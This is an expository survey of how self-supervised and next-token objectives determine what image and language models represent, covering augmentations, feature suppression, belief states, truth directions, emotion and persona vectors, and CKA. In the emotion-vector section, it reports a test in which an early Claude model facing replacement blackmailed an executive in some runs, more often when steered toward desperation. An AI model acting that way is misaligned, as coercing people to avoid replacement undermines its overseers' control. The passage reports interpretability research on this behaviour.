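This differs from the earlier JEPA loss in two ways. The target encoder $\bar f$ is a copy of the encoder $f$ whose weights are a running average of $f$'s past weights, and the stop-gradient operator, sg, makes each training step treat the target as fixed. In practice these two measures keep the network from collapsing. Other versions, such as LeJEPA, add a penalty instead. Both methods make the representations vary between images, but neither specifies which properties of the images they should vary with. The network can lower the loss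 by dropping details it cannot predict and by representing things that are easy to predict.

### A weak signal in strong noise

Suppose each photograph is fully described by two independent numbers, a signal $s$ with variance 1 and noise $n$ with variance 9. The signal might be the shape of a dog's ears, and the noise might be the brightness of the scene. The network has to summarise both in a single number.

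If the network trains by reconstruction, a linear decoder rebuilds $s$ and $n$ from that number. If the number keeps only the signal $s$, the decoder can't recover the noise $n$, and the error is 9. Keeping only the noise reduces the error to 1. No mixture of the two does better, so the network keeps the brightness and discards the ears.

Now suppose the network trains by matching views. Both views of a photograph share $s$, but each has its own independent noise, perhaps because an augmentation resets the brightness at random. The code $z$ must have variance 1, which rules out collapse, and the loss is $\mathbb{E}(z_1 - z_2)^2$. With $z = s$, the views match exactly and the loss is 0. With $z = n/3$, the loss is the variance of the difference between two independent numbers of variance 1, which is 2, so the network keeps the signal. Both losses would be the same if the noise had a variance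 of 9,000, because the code is always scaled to variance 1.

This success depends on the noise being different in the two views. Suppose the photographer prints a watermark on every picture, different for each picture but identical in both of its views. A code that contains only the watermark also has a loss of 0, as does any mixture of watermark and signal, so minimising the loss no longer singles out the ears. If cropping then adds even a little independent variation to the signal in each view, say with variance 0.1, the signal's two codes correlate at $1/1.1$ and its loss rises to $2(1 - 1/1.1) = 0.18$. The watermark's loss is still 0, so it becomes the best code.

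Reconstruction looks much better when the noise is weak. If the noise variance is cut to 0.25, the error is 0.25 when the network keeps the signal and 1 when it keeps the noise, so it recovers the ears without any views or augmentations. A faint watermark, with variance 0.1, wouldn't change this, because reconstruction doesn't favor features that are the same in two views.

### How well the augmentations have to fit

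The matching example assumed that the two views had independent noise. But two crops of a real photograph usually share much of its background, which acts like the watermark unless an augmentation disturbs it. *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) works out how much disturbance reconstruction and joint embedding each need, using linear networks, for which the best weights can be written down exactly. Joint embedding includes contrastive losses as well as methods such as DINO and BYOL, which match views without using negatives (the unmatched views that a contrastive loss pushes apart).

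In their model, the photograph has the signal in some components and irrelevant noise in others. The augmentation adds new noise of the same kind to each view, $\alpha$ times as large as the original noise, and may also accidentally disturb the signal. The better the designer knows what is irrelevant, the larger $\alpha$ can be.

With the earlier numbers and an accidental disturbance to the signal of variance 0.5, the correlation between two views is $1/1.5$ for the signal and $1/(1+\alpha^2)$ for the noise. Matching therefore keeps the signal rather than the noise when $\alpha^2$ exceeds 0.5, whatever the noise's own variance.

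Reconstruction has to rebuild the original photograph from a disturbed view. It can recover $1/1.5$, or 0.67, of the signal's variance of 1, and $9/(1+\alpha^2)$ of the noise's variance of 9. It therefore favors the signal only when $\alpha^2$ exceeds 12.5, which means the augmentation would have to add noise with about three and a half times the standard deviation of the noise already there. If the noise variance is 0.25 instead, reconstruction can recover at most 0.25 from the noise, so it keeps the signal even at $\alpha = 0$. Matching still needs $\alpha^2$ above 0.5 to keep the signal.

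The theorem generalises this comparison to many components. Reconstruction works with less carefully chosen augmentations than joint embedding when all the irrelevant components are weak, and the reverse is true when they are all strong. In the example with one signal, the two methods need equally well-chosen augmentations when the noise has the same variance as the signal. If an augmentation falls below the threshold, some noise stays in the representation even with infinitely many unlabelled photographs. Labels can make up for a bad augmentation, because the same label appears with many different backgrounds and the network learns to ignore them.

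Van Assel and colleagues also tested deep networks on photographs with pixelation, noise or blur. Between the mildest and the most severe corruption, linear-probe accuracy fell by an average of 25.1 percent for a masked autoencoder, 10.5 percent for DINO and 12.4 percent for BYOL. This fits the theorem, but the methods differ in their augmentations as well as their loss, and the augmentations may account for part of the gap. DINO and BYOL normally train with colour changes and blur, while a masked autoencoder relies mostly on hiding patches.

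*VJEPA* (Huang, 2026) reports a similar advantage for latent prediction over time in a toy linear system with a "noisy TV", a source of large, irrelevant variation. Two models that predicted representations filtered out this variation, while models that reconstructed the observations did not.

### Augmentations and negatives as a specification

Kataoka, Nagano and Oizumi (2025), in *Exploring Internal Representation of Self-Supervised Networks*, list typical augmentation settings for a contrastive network. Crops cover between 8 and 100 percent of the picture, half the pictures are mirrored, colours shift at random, and one picture in five turns grey. Anyone who trains with these settings assumes that position, size, left and right, and much of colour are irrelevant. That is reasonable for telling dogs from trucks, but on chest X-rays, mirroring would remove the reason to represent which side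 the heart is on.

Such a specification can contain a lot of information. Esser and colleagues illustrate this with points on two intersecting discs in three-dimensional space, where each disc is a class. They trained a network to match each point with a copy rotated within its own disc. The resulting representation almost separated the classes, while a nonlinear version of PCA gave an uninformative one. But rotating a point within its disc requires knowing which disc it is on, so this augmentation supplies much of the information that labels would. Randomly masking coordinates doesn't require knowing the disc, and it also came close to separating the classes.

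Augmentations can also erase useful features unintentionally. *Divide and Conquer Self-Supervised Learning for High-Content Imaging* (2025) points out that a network trained this way learns features that vary more across images than they do under augmentation. If an augmentation stretches and bends each image, a small but meaningful change in shape looks like part of the stretching. This loss is hard to avoid because the designer may not know in advance that such a feature exists.

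The choice of negatives determines which differences the network is trained to represent. A property shared by every candidate in a batch doesn't help the network find the right partner. *Your contrastive learning problem is secretly a distribution alignment problem* (2025) includes a formal version of this claim, in which every network that minimises the loss suppresses features whose values are the same across all matched and unmatched examples. For example, a batch in which every picture has the same watermark doesn't train the network to represent the watermark, and a batch containing only huskies doesn't train it to represent breed.

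### How an easy feature displaces a useful one

Suppose that each photograph in a batch has a different printed serial number, visible in both crops. Once the network can read the number, it can pick the matching crop every time. It can also spread the numbers evenly over the space of representations, which brings both terms of InfoNCE near their minimum. Almost no gradient then remains to build a representation of the dog. Researchers call this feature suppression, and it is how snow used up the error in the two-weight model.

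The useful feature need not conflict with the easy one, and there may be room for both, but the loss requires only one way to separate the pairs. *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026) summarises experiments from 2021 in which researchers deliberately put competing features into images. A few bits of an easily learned shared feature could weaken or completely prevent the learning of the others.

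*Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression* defines suppression relative to a list of target features. Suppression occurs if at least one of them cannot be recovered from the representation. To detect it, a designer has to name the features and test for each one, because neither a low contrastive loss nor a good score on some other task shows whether a feature has been suppressed.

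*Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* describes one remedy, which is to draw each photograph's negatives from its own cluster of similar pictures. The feature that defines the cluster then no longer distinguishes the photograph from its negatives, so the network has to use another feature. But the formal result above implies that if the clusters happen to follow breed, this remedy removes the reward for representing breed.

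### How close contrastive training comes to training with labels

Contrastive networks often represent object classes well even though they push photographs of the same class apart. Luthra, Mishra and Galanti (2025), in *On the Alignment Between Supervised and Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, examined why by training networks from the same starting weights on the same batches and augmentations. One network used the ordinary contrastive loss, and another used labels only to remove photographs of the same class from the set it pushed apart.

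They compared the two networks with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similar each network's representations of every pair of photographs are, then how well the two patterns of similarity agree. A score of 1 means perfect agreement. After 1,000 training passes through Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, the two networks scored 0.87.

The number of classes explains much of this. In a batch of 1,024 photographs from 200 classes, only about five belong to any one class, so removing them barely changes the loss. With ten classes, there would be about a hundred photographs per class. As expected, Luthra and colleagues found that the agreement increased with the number of classes. The agreement declined when training continued much longer, and their mathematical guarantee becomes too loose to be informative after the first few passes of large-scale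 training.

The usual supervised contrastive loss uses labels more strongly, since it also pulls all photographs of a class together. Its agreement with ordinary contrastive training was only 0.043. The finding that contrastive learning is nearly supervised therefore holds for a mild kind of supervision, in which labels only keep the loss from pushing apart photographs of the same class. Labels still improved linear probe accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet, which was 44.6 percent with the ordinary contrastive loss, 45.8 percent with the mild version, 48.7 percent with the usual supervised contrastive loss and 52.6 percent with a plain classification loss.

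### Which features latent prediction keeps

Some networks learn by predicting the next frame of a video in their own representation. Several researchers have described these networks as favouring slow or predictable features, judged one at a time. If this is right, such a network would lose a traffic light that changes at random, which would be a serious problem for a driving system.

*Predictive Closure* (Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg, 2026) argues that this reasoning leaves out what the light predicts. A cyclist at the junction rides or stops depending on the light's colour. If the network represents the cyclist, it needs that colour to predict what the cyclist will do next.

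Their account applies to whole sets of features. Write $Y_t(S)$ for the values of the features in a set $S$ in frame $t$. Assuming that prediction errors are Gaussian and that the guard against collapse fixes the representation's capacity, they prove that ideal training selects

$$S^\star \in \arg\max_{S}\; I\big(Y_t(S);\, Y_{t+1}(S)\big)$$

where $I$ is mutual information and $S$ ranges over the sets that exactly fill the capacity. This best set is the predictive closure. Equivalently, training minimises the sum of two quantities. One is the uncertainty about the set's next values that would remain even if the network saw everything in the current frame. The other, predictive leakage, is the help in predicting those values that the current frame offers and the set leaves out.

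A small calculation shows why a representation might keep the light. Suppose it has room for two yes-or-no features. The light is red or green at random in each frame, and its current colour determines whether the cyclist moves in the next. A billboard shows one of two pictures, which stays the same from one frame to the next 90 percent of the time. Keeping the billboard and the cyclist leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the next picture and one bit about the cyclist, or 1.47 in total. Keeping the light and the cyclist leaves one bit, all of it about the light's next colour. The best pair therefore excludes the billboard, even though it is the only one of the three features that can be predicted from its own past.

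To test this, Levy and colleagues trained small networks on sequences of photo collages, with a representation of only three numbers so that features had to compete. At each step, one of two photographs changed. With probability $q$, a small patch of light determined which one; otherwise the choice was random. A new coin toss set the light each time. As they raised $q$, a probe could read the light more accurately from the representation, even though the light was no easier to predict.

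In another test, the network had limited space to represent two pairs of photographs. Making one photograph a better predictor of its partner strengthened the representation of that pair and weakened that of the other, even though the photographs in the other pair predicted each other as well as before. Enlarging a group of mutually predictive photographs until it was too big for the available space also weakened its representation.

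The account suggests a way to influence what a network keeps. Levy and colleagues added a loss for reconstructing one photograph, and the representation of its predictive partner improved too, although the added loss did not involve the partner. A designer who cannot write a loss for the intended feature may be able to write one for something that feature predicts. This result comes from one training run per setting. All the tests use simple synthetic sequences, so the size of these effects in large networks is unknown.

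The older worry still applies in one important case. *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* reported that a probe could hardly read a cue from the representation, even though the cue determined which action would earn a reward. Predictive closure implies this outcome, because the cue changed at random, predicted nothing else in the image, and was useful only for earning the reward, which was not part of the training objective.

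The account also applies to the watermark, because a pattern that stays fixed throughout a sequence is perfectly predictable and so adds no uncertainty. Levy and colleagues cite an experiment in which a small fixed pattern took up most of the representation, and another in which a network tracked the slowly changing score in the video game Pong while suppressing the ball.

### One set of questionnaires under different objectives

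The choice of objective can also change the conclusions researchers draw from a dataset. In *Different representation learning objectives recover distinct latent structures*, Cao, Kyriakides and Vrasidas (2026) analysed questionnaires from preschools in Cyprus. Teachers answered 139 questions about their own wellbeing and work, and 82 about each child's behaviour, which gave 757 matched teacher-child pairs.

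PCA on the children's answers produced four groups, ranging from well-adapted children to those at high behavioural risk. A contrastive network learned to match each teacher's answers with those about the right child. It placed the right child among its top ten guesses 56.1 percent of the time, compared with 2.0 percent for PCA, but children in different clusters of its representation differed little in behaviour. When Cao and colleagues added a loss for predicting behaviour, distinct clusters appeared and the top-ten matching rate fell to 4.4 percent.

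Someone who saw only one of these analyses might take its groups for the natural structure of the data. But the study is small, with 757 pairs from just 96 teachers in one country. The matching test used the same pairs as the training, so some of the 56 percent may be memorisation. Since teachers filled in both questionnaires, the network may also have matched how each teacher tends to answer forms, much as an image network matches watermarks. PCA had an advantage on behaviour because it had defined the groups. The combined loss started above 5,000, while the contrastive loss alone started near 30, so the behaviour term probably dominated the training. A different weighting might have preserved more of the matching.

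### Comparisons of trained image models

Giakoumoglou and colleagues collect probe results for published image networks on two very different tasks: naming the main object in ImageNet photographs, and judging distance in CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes of simple shapes.

| Network | Training objective | Naming objects (%) | Judging distance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | Match different views | 80.1 | 53.4 |
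| Masked autoencoder | Reconstruct hidden pixels | 77.2 | 72.4 |
| I-JEPA | Predict hidden representations | 79.3 | 72.4 |
| data2vec | Predict hidden representations | 77.3 | 53.0 |

DINO is best at naming but far behind the masked autoencoder at judging distance. It is trained to treat crops at different scales as equivalent, which does less to encourage it to represent how far away things are. The masked autoencoder and I-JEPA in the table are much larger than DINO, but size doesn't explain the gap, because an I-JEPA of about DINO's size still scored 70.7 percent on distance.

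Data2vec also predicts representations of hidden patches, without matching differently cropped views, but it did no better than DINO on distance. So a designer can't tell from an objective's family alone whether the network will retain depth information.

Sparse autoencoders let researchers examine individual features more closely. Three recent comparisons that use them include DINOv2 and either CLIP or SigLIP. DINOv2, a successor to DINO, learns by matching views and predicting masked patches, while CLIP and SigLIP learn contrastively to match photographs with captions. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports features for depth, perspective and image tilt that were active only in DINOv2, and features in SigLIP that respond both to a thing and to the written word for it. Captions are a plausible explanation, since they often repeat words that appear in the picture and seldom mention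 the camera angle.

*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes cultural features in CLIP, including one for Brazil. A search in DINOv2 also found a feature that responds to Brazilian images. To tell whether the two networks share a concept, one would have to check whether each feature responds to flags, street scenes and football shirts alike, and what else activates it.

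*Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also reports different numbers of active features per image, with averages of about five for CLIP, eight for I-JEPA and nine for DINOv2. These counts depend partly on how the sparse autoencoder was set up, so CLIP's lower count doesn't establish that captions lead a network to represent fewer things. The networks were also trained on different data, so none of the three comparisons isolates the effect of the objective.

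### A table of choices

The choice between these objectives depends mainly on how the intended concept compares with everything else in the image, including how large or faint it is, whether it stays the same between views, and whether it predicts other things.

| Objective | Tends to keep | Tends to drop | Sign that it has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | Properties that views of one photograph share and other photographs lack | Whatever the augmentations change, and useful features once an easier one separates the pairs | The loss is low, but a probe cannot read the intended concept, or matching fails when someone covers a watermark |
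| Masked reconstruction | Whatever explains most of the pixel variation, often including layout and depth | Faint or small features, however important | Reconstructions look good, but simple probes do badly and get much worse with added noise |
| Latent prediction | Sets of features that predict one another, and anything that stays fixed | Unpredictable features that help predict nothing else in the representation | The prediction error is tiny, but the representation hardly varies or mostly tracks a static background |

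## What next-token prediction makes a language model represent

In the experiments on image sequences, a network kept information about the patch of light because it helped predict something else. Language models can learn to represent moods, speakers and facts during pretraining for a similar reason. Their loss is minus the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual next token. It has no separate term for moods, speakers or facts, but these affect what people write, so representing them can lower the loss.

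### Clues to what lies behind a text

Suppose a model has read this much of a complaint:

> I've rung your helpline four times about the boiler. It's the 5G mast that keeps switching it off, and nobody calls me back. Your service has been

The topic makes "radiator" more likely later in the message than "passport". "Rung" suggests a British writer, who will probably spell "colour" with a "u". The claim that phone masts switch off boilers is false, so the writer may make other false claims. The writer is also angry, which affects the very next word.

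Tracking the customer's mood lowers the model's loss. Suppose the next word is either "appalling" or "excellent", and half of all customers are angry. Angry customers write "appalling" 90 percent of the time, and satisfied ones write "excellent" 90 percent of the time. A model that ignores mood does best by giving each word a probability of 0.5, for an average loss of 0.69 nats. A model that works out the mood from the earlier sentences can reduce that to 0.33 nats. The difference is the mutual information between the mood and the next word.

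The text doesn't state the mood, so a model can at best assign probabilities to the possible moods. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of inference in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They trained transformers, the architecture behind most language models, on sequences from processes with known hidden states, and calculated what an ideal observer would believe about the hidden state after each token. The networks represented these beliefs linearly, including information about the future beyond what predicting the next token required.

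Next-token training doesn't guarantee this. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves that, for some distributions of sequences, the vector a model uses to predict the next token need not contain a full set of beliefs about what comes later, because it only has to determine one token. If the writer's nationality doesn't affect the next word, the model can leave it out of the vector and infer it again from "rung" when it matters.

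### When tracking truth lowers the loss

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) explains how a model could learn to separate true statements from false ones without labels. It proposes that false statements tend to appear near other false statements. In a collection of news articles, 2.09 percent of events were labeled "certain-false", and two events from the same article both had this label about twice as often as chance would predict. This is only loose support, because the label marks events that an article presents as not having happened, rather than errors in the article.

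They then trained small transformers on an artificial language. Each example has two subjects, each followed by an attribute, as in "France Paris Japan Tokyo". With probability $\rho$ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that has memorised the correct attributes can check the first one and adjust its confidence in the second. If there are very many possible attributes, $|\mathcal{A}|$ of them, the average loss on the second is

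$$\begin{aligned} \text{without checking:}\quad & H(\rho) + (1-\rho)\log|\mathcal{A}| \\ \text{with checking:}\quad & (1-\rho)\log|\mathcal{A}| \end{aligned}$$

where $H(\rho) = -\rho\log\rho - (1-\rho)\log(1-\rho)$. Tracking truth therefore saves $H(\rho)$, which is 0.69 when half the examples are true and only 0.056 when 99 percent are.

Even the smaller improvement in prediction was enough for a one-layer model to separate true examples from false ones. When 99 percent of the examples were true, the model memorised the attributes within 1,000 batches, and after about 7,500 batches a linear probe could suddenly distinguish true examples from false ones. When every example was true, so checking for truth could not improve prediction, the separation never appeared.

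Llama-3-8B, an ordinary pretrained language model, shows some of the same behaviour. It gave the correct ending of a sentence about 4.6 times less probability after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding the average difference between its representations of true and false statements tended to raise that probability again. Ravfogel and colleagues don't expect large models to use exactly the same mechanism as their small model.

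### Hidden concepts and their log probabilities

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, offer a general theory of why such properties appear as directions. They assume that a set of hidden, discrete concepts $c$ generates both the text so far, $x$, and the next token, $y$. One value of $c$ might be "angry, British, writing about a boiler". Given the concepts, the next token doesn't depend on the earlier text in any other way, so

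$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_c p(y \mid c)\, p(c \mid x)$$

By Bayes' rule, it also follows that for every possible $c$,

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \log p(y \mid c) + \log p(c \mid x) - \log p(c \mid x, y)$$

Now average both sides over the concepts, weighting each by $p(c \mid y)$. The first term on the right then depends only on the token. The second is a weighted sum of the log probabilities of the concepts given the text, and Liu and colleagues treat the last as an error to keep small. A language model computes $\log p(y \mid x)$ as $f(x)^\top g(y)$ minus a term that is the same for every token, so comparing enough tokens determines $f$, much as in the proof of linear identifiability. The result is

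$$f(x) \approx A\,[\log p(c_i \mid x)]_i + b$$

where $c_i$ runs through every combination of concept values, and $A$ and $b$ are the same for all texts. So the representation is approximately a linear function of the log probabilities that a well-informed reader would give to the concepts.

Logarithms suit this because they turn combining evidence into addition. Suppose the odds that the writer is angry start at 1 to 1, and two independent clues are each three times as likely from an angry writer as from a satisfied one. The odds rise to 3 to 1 and then 9 to 1, while each clue adds about 1.1 to their natural logarithm, taking it from 0 to 1.1 to 2.2.

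If two texts differ only in a yes-or-no concept, such as whether the writer is angry, their representations differ along the same direction whatever the texts are about. This would explain why the difference between the representations of "man" and "woman" resembles the one between "king" and "queen". Steering along that direction changes the odds of the concept, and a linear probe can measure them. A probe for anger measures how likely it is, given the text, that the writer is angry, so a writer who fakes anger convincingly would get the same reading as one who is angry.

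### How well real text fits the theory

The assumption that earlier text affects the next word only through the hidden concepts is demanding. Grammar makes "been" the probable next word after "Your service has", and the writer may repeat an engineer's name later in the complaint. The hidden concepts would therefore have to include the grammar, the name and much of the exact wording. Such a complete set could satisfy the equation, but people would recognise few of the concepts in it.

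The theory also requires that the text and the next token together nearly determine the concepts. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a speaker's intent or tone may never show in the words, which is why their result is approximate. To keep the error small, they also assume that certain tokens, on their own, give almost the same evidence about the concepts. But they build $A$ from the differences in that evidence, so this assumption also shrinks the part of the representation that carries the concepts. They don't show that this part stays larger than the error.

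Even when the formula holds, some concepts may not be recoverable. Thirty yes-or-no concepts have over a billion combinations, but a representation has only thousands of numbers, so $A$ must discard most distinctions.

Liu and colleagues tested one consequence of the theory on several families of language models, using 27 pairs of inputs that each differed in one concept. They compared the direction between the representations of the two inputs with the weights of a linear classifier. The direction matched the weights when both were for the same concept and mostly didn't when the concepts differed, as predicted. However, the classifiers learned from the same pairs that supplied the directions, and unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are usually close to perpendicular, so many other theories would predict the same result. The theory is more useful for explaining why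 linear directions are plausible than as evidence that a given model has a given concept.

### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The most detailed study of such concepts is *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, by Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic. They looked for representations of 171 emotions in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics. They then fed the stories back in and averaged the model's representations from the fiftieth token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. To get each emotion's vector, they subtracted the average over all emotions from that emotion's average, and removed the directions that accounted for half the variation in emotionally neutral text.

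The two main directions of variation among these vectors resemble those that psychologists find in human ratings. One correlates with valence, or how pleasant an emotion is, at $r = 0.81$, and the other with arousal, or how intense it is, at $r = 0.66$. The comparison covers the 45 emotions that had both kinds of data. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports valence correlations of 0.83 and 0.76 in two open models.

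Sofroniew and colleagues then used the vectors to steer the model. They had it choose between pairs of activities and converted its choices into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. In another test, an early version of the model played an email assistant that was about to be replaced by another AI system and had found out about an executive's affair. It resorted to blackmail in 22 percent of runs. Adding a small amount of the "desperate" vector raised this to 72 percent, and adding "calm" reduced it to zero. Both "happy" and "sad" lowered the rate, so the effect doesn't depend only on whether the emotion is positive or negative.

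The vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the current text, rather than persistently following one character's state. One would expect this from an objective that only rewards predicting text. Their activity during the assistant's reply correlated more strongly with their activity just before the reply (0.87) than with their activity at the end of the user's message (0.59).

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, a shorter account of the study, describes the vectors as inherited from pretraining, with post-training (the later stages) shaping when they activate. Sofroniew and colleagues applied the same vectors to the model before and after post-training, and the activations correlated at 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally difficult ones. Post-training increased activation of "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy", and decreased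 activation of "playful", "enthusiastic" and "spiteful". The changes were similar on both kinds of prompt ($r = 0.90$), so post-training seems to have shifted the assistant's general tone more than its response to particular situations. The comparison assumes that each vector represents the same concept in both models, but the study didn't measure whether the directions had changed.

*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) provides more direct evidence that pretraining is enough. Hollowell used Claude to generate 205,200 new stories and ran them through a model with no post-training. Valence correlated with human ratings at 0.72. Arousal reached 0.67, but only in late layers and with all 171 emotions included, so Hollowell doesn't count it as replicated.

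### How much comes from word associations

Hollowell also found much of the emotional geometry, though not arousal, in the model's fixed vectors for individual tokens, before the model processes any context. Sofroniew and colleagues had expected something like this and treated the match with human ratings as a sanity check.

In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) used static word vectors to try to identify which of twelve emotions a story was about. Each vector summarises which other words a word tends to occur with, and stays the same in every sentence. Barenholtz averaged the vectors of all the words in a story, which discards their order. Another model wrote the stories, with instructions like Anthropic's never to name the emotion. The method was right 41 to 51 percent of the time, compared with 8.3 percent for random guessing. A story about grief uses words that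 occur near "grief" even if it never uses the word itself.

So even if we can read an emotion from a representation of a story that doesn't name it, that doesn't show that the model has more than a good record of which words go together. Other tests provide stronger evidence. Sofroniew and colleagues gave the model a message from someone who had taken Tylenol and felt great, and changed only the dose, from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams. The early layers showed no clear difference, but in later layers the "terrified" vector became more active at the dangerous dose. Averaging word vectors can't explain this well, because the other words, including the cheerful ones, stayed the same. Barenholtz agrees that evidence about the model itself is most likely to come from such tests and from the steering results.

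### Persona vectors early in pretraining

A persona vector is a direction in a model's representations that corresponds to a character trait. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for vectors for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) in 17 versions of the open model OLMo-3-7B saved during pretraining. For "evil", they described a character called Alex as either harmful or harmless, and had the model continue situations such as Alex finding a neighbour's wallet. A second model discarded continuations that were incoherent or didn't show the intended trait. The persona vector was the difference between the model's average representations of the remaining harmful and harmless continuations.

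Vectors that could steer the model appeared within the first 0.22 percent of pretraining. The method only works on a model that can write coherently, so the vectors may have formed even earlier. The traits developed at different speeds. Steering toward evil reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while humour had barely emerged by the end.

The early vectors' cosine similarity to the final ones started at around 0.3, which is well above chance in so many dimensions but far from a match. The harmful continuations came to include more sadism as training went on. Even so, vectors from early pretraining could steer the fully post-trained model. This fits the persona selection model, which holds that post-training brings out one of the many characters a model has already learned to imitate.

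The earliest available version of Apertus-8B, a second open model, came 1.4 percent of the way through pretraining and already had persona vectors. But most of its "evil" vectors from before late pretraining had almost no effect on the post-trained model.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues infer that these directions help with next-token prediction, since nothing else in pretraining rewards them. That is plausible, but they didn't train a model on the same text with a different objective. The directions also appear when the model has barely begun training, so they may only represent hostile vocabulary. A model may learn that long before it represents a character who intends harm, and steering along a direction for either could produce nastier text.

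### Human categories and typical members

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer et al., 2025) compares more than 40 models with data from classic psychology experiments on how people sort things into categories. The data cover 1,049 items in 34 categories and include ratings of how typical each item is of its category. For example, people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin.

Shani and colleagues grouped the models' representations into clusters and measured how closely the clusters matched the human categories, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The average score was about 0.55 at each model's best layer. Static word vectors scored nearly as high. In OLMo-7B, the score rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 training steps.

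Typicality was much harder to find. Shani and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between an item and its category, such as "robin" and "bird", and compared it with people's ratings of how typical the item is. For most models that predict the next token, the rank correlation was below 0.15. BERT, an older and smaller model trained to fill in missing words, reached 0.38. But next-token training doesn't determine cosine similarities, so a low correlation shows only that this measure doesn't recover typicality, and a probe might still find it.

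They also scored each grouping by adding two quantities: the number of bits that an item's category provides about which item it is, and the average squared distance between items and the centre of their category. A low score means the grouping compresses the items well without putting very different ones together. The models' clusters scored lower than the human categories, and Shani and colleagues conclude that language models compress more aggressively and lose nuance that people keep.

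However, the comparison favours the models' clusters, because the clustering method forms groups that keep distances in the representation small, whereas people choose categories for many other purposes. The human categories would probably score worse even if the model represented every nuance that people care about. The typicality result is better evidence of a difference, although it depends on cosine similarity.

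There is some reason to expect next-token prediction to lose nuance. If a customer wrote "appalling", the loss on that example does not reward the model for the probability it placed on "dreadful", so some researchers use a set of related words as the target instead. Over many examples the model can still learn that the two words are interchangeable, but only from the contexts in which people use them.

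### What people write about a thing

How often people write about something doesn't match how often it occurs or how typical it is. They seldom mention that a banana is yellow, because readers know, and are more likely to mention its colour if it is unusual. A model that predicts text well has to reproduce this pattern. It may also represent the usual colour if that helps it predict other text, but it is trained only to predict the words.

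Llama-2-7B may have learned a lot about how people write about places without forming anything like a map. Barenholtz found that a linear probe on the model could predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, explaining 88 percent of the variance. But knowing only which country each place is in would explain at least 96 percent. Within countries, the predictions correlated with the true positions at only 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. Text about a town often reveals its country through language, institutions and neighbouring places, but less often where in the country it is. When Barenholtz left a whole continent out of the probe's training, its predictions there were worse than guessing the continent's average position.

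The emotion vectors have a similar limit. A desperation direction learned from human writing represents how desperate people behave in that writing, including in fiction. Steering with it can strongly change the model's behavior, as the blackmail test shows, but this does not mean that the direction accurately describes how real people behave or that the model feels anything.

For truth, the gap between the thing and the writing can be a direct conflict. Suppose 70 percent of the texts that say how much of the brain people use give the popular answer, ten percent, and the rest correctly say all of it. If nothing else distinguishes the texts, a model that gives the myth probability $q$ has an average loss of

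$$-0.7 \log q - 0.3 \log (1 - q)$$

which is lowest at $q = 0.7$. The best predictor repeats the myth as often as people do. Representing that it is false could still help the model predict what a neurologist would write, but so could representing which answer neurologists prefer.

In the artificial language of Ravfogel and colleagues, the "true" attribute is the one that most often follows a subject in the training data. If a model learned about brains in the same way, its truth direction would classify the myth as true. A probe trained on capital cities wouldn't reveal the problem, because the most common answer there is almost always correct. Popular misconceptions could reveal it, because there the common answer and the correct one differ.

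## How much the objective matters beside data, architecture and size

A designer whose network has formed the wrong concept can change the objective, collect different data, choose another architecture or train a larger network. Whether each change is worth the effort depends on how much it alters the representation. Researchers have mostly studied this by comparing dozens of networks that others had already trained, which requires a measure of how similar two representations are.

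### Two measures of similarity

Comparing networks neuron by neuron fails because two networks can represent the same property in different neurons and may have different numbers of neurons. Both common measures instead compare how each network's representations of different inputs relate to one another.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Luthra and colleagues used to compare contrastive networks, comes from Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. Let $X$ hold one network's representations, with a row for each photograph and a column for each neuron, and let $Y$ hold the other's. After subtracting each column's average, the linear version is

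$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. This equals the cosine similarity between two tables, $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$, which contain the dot product of every pair of photographs in each network. It runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose three networks are given the same four photographs, which show a husky on snow, a husky on grass, a wolf on snow and a wolf on grass. The first network represents only the animal, as $1, 1, -1, -1$, and the second represents only the background, as $1, -1, 1, -1$. The CKA between these two is 0. The third network represents both properties, with one number for each, and its CKA with the animal-only network is 0.71.

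Tripling the third network's animal number would raise the CKA to 0.99, while tripling its background number instead would lower it to 0.11. The network has the same information in all three cases, and a linear last layer could make the same predictions in each. Rotating or uniformly rescaling a representation does not change its CKA, but stretching it more in some directions than in others can, and the training loss often does not determine that stretching.

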